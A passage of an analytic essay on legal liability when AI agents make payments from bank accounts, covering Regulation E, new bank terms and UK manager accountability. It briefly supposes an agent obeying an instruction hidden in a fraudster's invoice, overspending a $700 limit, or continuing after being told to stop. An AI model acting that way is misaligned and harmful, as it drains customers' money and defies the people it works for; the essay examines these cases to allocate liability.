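| Factor | Baker's points | Average of those who just passed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 110 | 170 | −60 |
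| Length of credit history | 60 | 85 | −25 |
| Income | 140 | 145 | −5 |

The lender would give payment history and length of credit history as the main reasons. She would then know what to check, and if the missed payment is a recording error she can get it corrected. She still would not know whether the model gives payment history the right weight. With a more complex model, in which the effect of one factor depends on the others, different methods of explaining a decision can produce different reasons for the same refusal.

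The United States and the EU also treat credit agencies differently. In the EU, after *SCHUFA*, the agency may be treated as having made the lending decision. In the United States, if a lender refuses someone because of a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires the lender to name the agency and state that the agency did not make the decision. The applicant can get a free copy of the report and dispute mistakes in it, so the lender explains the decision and the agency corrects the data.

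### A customer who gave an agent her password

For electronic payments from American consumers' accounts, liability depends mainly on whether the payment was "unauthorized". Regulation E defines an unauthorized transfer as one that someone other than the customer started without actual authority and from which the customer received no benefit. Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026, effective from May) repeats this definition.

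Regulation E does not treat a payment as unauthorized if the customer gave the person who made it her card, password or other means of access, unless she has told the bank that this person may no longer make transfers. The official commentary gives a family member or colleague as an example. If she gives her brother her password to pay a $200 bill and he takes $3,000, she bears the loss.

An AI agent is neither a human being nor an organisation, so it does not count as a "person" in the regulation. One could treat the company that runs the agent as the person who received the password. Or one could treat the agent as the customer's tool, in which case she started the payment herself. Both readings lead to the same result if the agent simply makes a mistake, but other cases are less clear:

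| What happens | Probable result under Regulation E |
|---|---|
| The agent pays $3,000 instead of $300 | The customer bears the loss |
| It pays after she told the bank to stop accepting its payments | Unauthorised |
| It pays after she cancelled its access only in the agent's own app | The customer bears the loss until the bank hears from her |
| A thief steals her password from the agent's maker and uses it | Unauthorised, because she never gave the thief access |
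| A fraudster hides an instruction in an invoice and the agent obeys it | Unsettled |

If a thief uses a customer's stolen password to take $3,000 and she reports it within two business days of learning about the theft, she loses at most $50. If she takes longer but reports it within 60 days of the bank sending the statement, she loses at most $500. After the 60 days, she can lose everything taken from then until she tells the bank. If her software agent makes the $3,000 payment by mistake, she may lose the whole amount even if she reports it immediately.

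The fraudulent invoice is the hardest case. The agent had the customer's password, which suggests that she bears the loss. But under the commentary, a transfer is unauthorised when a criminal gets the means of access from the customer by fraud, and one could argue that taking control of the agent is equivalent. The bank would reply that the criminal never had the password and only got the agent to pay, just as a fraudster might trick the customer into paying. Under Wells Fargo's agreement, a payment the customer was tricked into authorising still counts as authorised.

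Regulation E does not cover business accounts or wire transfers, so a bakery whose agent sends a wire can't rely on it. Where the regulation does apply, a bank can't use its terms to take away the protection, because the underlying statute bars agreements that waive the customer's rights. If a dispute over such a payment reaches court, the bank has to prove that the payment was authorised.

### The banks' new terms

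Wells Fargo's summary of its updated terms, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), says that requests from an outside AI tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you". The terms, which took effect on 24 November 2026, also let the bank block such tools. According to the National Law Review, the full section is stricter than the summary suggests, because it treats every transaction that an agent starts as authorised and disclaims any duty to monitor what agents do.

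The customer must also withdraw an agent's permission in time, keep evidence that she did so and show it to the bank on request, according to Realtid's *Bankerna*, a Swedish news report. She remains responsible until she notifies the bank. Regulation E has a similar rule, but it requires only that she notify the bank. If she had notified Wells Fargo and it refused a refund because she had not kept proof of what she told the agent, she might be able to challenge the refusal successfully.

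Other banks have made similar changes. Under JPMorgan Chase's new terms, which apply from 1 January 2027, a customer who gives an agent access authorises everything it does, the National Law Review reports. A Citibank spokesperson told TechCrunch that customers who give outside agents access "are responsible for activities conducted through those agents". According to TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers*, Citibank customers are responsible even if someone hacks the agent, but they take on no extra liability when they use the bank's own AI tools. PNC's terms prohibit transactions by outside agents unless the bank specifically permits them, according to EURweb's *Major Banks Warn About AI Access to Customer Accounts*.

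The contract term on hacking seems the most likely to conflict with Regulation E. If a criminal steals the password from the agent's maker and logs in, the customer did not give him access, and the bank can't make her responsible by contract.

The other terms resemble rules that banks already had for people. Under Wells Fargo's May agreement, transactions by someone the customer appoints to use her account count as authorised, "including those you did not want or intend", except where the law requires otherwise. A Citibank credit card agreement likewise makes the cardholder pay for transactions by anyone she lets use the account. But Wells Fargo gives a human delegate a separate login, which the customer can restrict to viewing the account, while an agent that uses her own password has no such restriction.

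### Whether the customer should pay

The case for the banks' terms is that the customer chose the agent, gave it instructions and may be the only one who knows what she asked for. The bank receives a valid login and a normal-looking payment. If it had to refund every agent's mistake, customers would have less reason to choose a reliable agent, and people who don't use agents would help pay for the errors through higher fees. A dishonest customer could also tell an agent to buy something and then claim the agent had misunderstood.

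The argument against holding the customer liable is that she can't inspect or repair the agent. Kacy Kim, a marketing professor quoted by Realtid, points out that consumers approve goals, not every click. Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, asks what happens if the customer does everything right and can prove she told the agent to stop, but it carries on. Under the new terms, she would apparently still be liable until she notified the bank.

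Putting the loss on the customer also weakens the bank's reason to prevent it. Suppose 100,000 customers use agents, and each year one in 200 of them loses $1,000, for a total of $500,000. A separate spending cap for agents would cost the bank $100,000 a year and prevent 60% of the losses, or $300,000. The cap is worth building, and a bank that bore the losses would build it. But if customers bear them, the bank would spend $100,000 and gain nothing except perhaps fewer complaints.

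The agent's maker may be able to prevent more errors than the customer or the bank can, but it doesn't pay directly for an error, whether the customer bears the loss or the bank refunds her. The customer could sue the maker, but she would have to prove what went wrong inside the agent, and the maker's terms may exclude such claims. A bank that had refunded her would at least have more money and more cases with which to pursue the maker.

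On 22 September 2026, six banks, including NatWest, ING and Bank of America, published principles for purchases made by AI agents. PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026) quotes them as saying that there is "unclear and inefficient allocation of liability" when things go wrong and that disputes don't involve everyone concerned. They add that consumers don't know whether they will be protected or whom to ask for help. About five weeks later, Bank of America warned its customers not to give agents their login details.

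In the same article, only 24% of Americans surveyed were willing to let an agent shop and pay for them. FinRegLab also says that clarifying who must resolve errors is one of its urgent priorities, and warns that gaps may leave consumers with the losses. In June 2026, the American congressman Bill Foster asked whether the law was ready for a payment that goes wrong because of an agent, according to Bank Policy Institute's *AI agents raise new questions around liability and consumer protection* (2026).

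Making the customer bear the loss seems fairest when the bank offers a limited connection and she gives the agent her password anyway. It seems least fair when the bank offers no safe way to use an agent or when the agent exceeds a limit it had accepted. David Sacks, a technology investor quoted by The Blaze (2026), argues that banks should support agents directed by their users. He gives the example of American Express, whose connection to Meta's Muse lets users grant, limit and withdraw access. He considers read-only access a sensible first step and full access with a password a different category of risk.

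To divide the loss this way, the bank would need a record of what the customer allowed. On 1 September, EMVCo (2026), which manages technical standards for payment cards, published a draft framework on how to establish that a consumer authorized an agent to buy. If such a record shows a limit of $700 and the agent spent $6,400, the parties need not argue about what the customer meant. They would still have to agree who pays, but they could at least tell whether the instruction was wrong or the agent failed to follow it.

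### Senior managers and nominal approvers

When a firm's own software makes a serious error, a British regulator can also punish the manager in charge. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began with banks in 2016, regulators must approve the people in a firm's most senior roles, and each of these managers has a written statement of their responsibilities. To penalise a manager under the regime's *duty of responsibility*, the regulator must show that the firm broke a rule, that the manager was responsible for that part of the business, and that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

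The regime also has conduct rules that require reasonable steps. In 2023 the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, a former chief information officer of TSB, £81,620 under one of these rules. In 2018 the bank had moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system, which failed and left many people unable to use their accounts normally. The PRA criticised Abarca for not doing enough to check that the supplier was ready. He was responsible for checking the supplier even though he had not written the software, and he did not have to understand every line of it to have that responsibility.

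The same approach could work for lending models and agents. A senior manager can't examine each loan, but can ask how the firm tested the model, who can switch it off and how many errors its reviewers catch. The test of reasonable steps also means that managers aren't blamed for every bad outcome. If a manager insisted on good tests and a rare fault still got through, the firm might owe compensation even though the manager did nothing wrong. But fear of a fine may lead managers to collect signatures and reports that protect themselves more than customers.

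A firm can easily collect signatures by having a junior employee sign off on the software's output. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone" because the employee absorbs the blame for a system she hardly controls, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. Green sees the same problem in oversight rules in government, which let officials blame the reviewer when the software fails.

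A clerk who must approve 2,000 payments in an eight-hour day has about 14 seconds for each. If she sees only the screen and needs her supervisor's permission to stop a payment, she probably cannot catch a fraudulent invoice. The record would still show her name and the time of her approval, although her manager could have given her more time or allowed her to stop payments.

British conduct rules apply to most staff in financial firms, so the clerk could still be punished. But an investigator who asks what each person could reasonably have done should look first at the manager. To support that inquiry, a firm would need to record the approval itself and also what the clerk saw, how long she had to review the payment, how often she had stopped payments before and what happened when she did.
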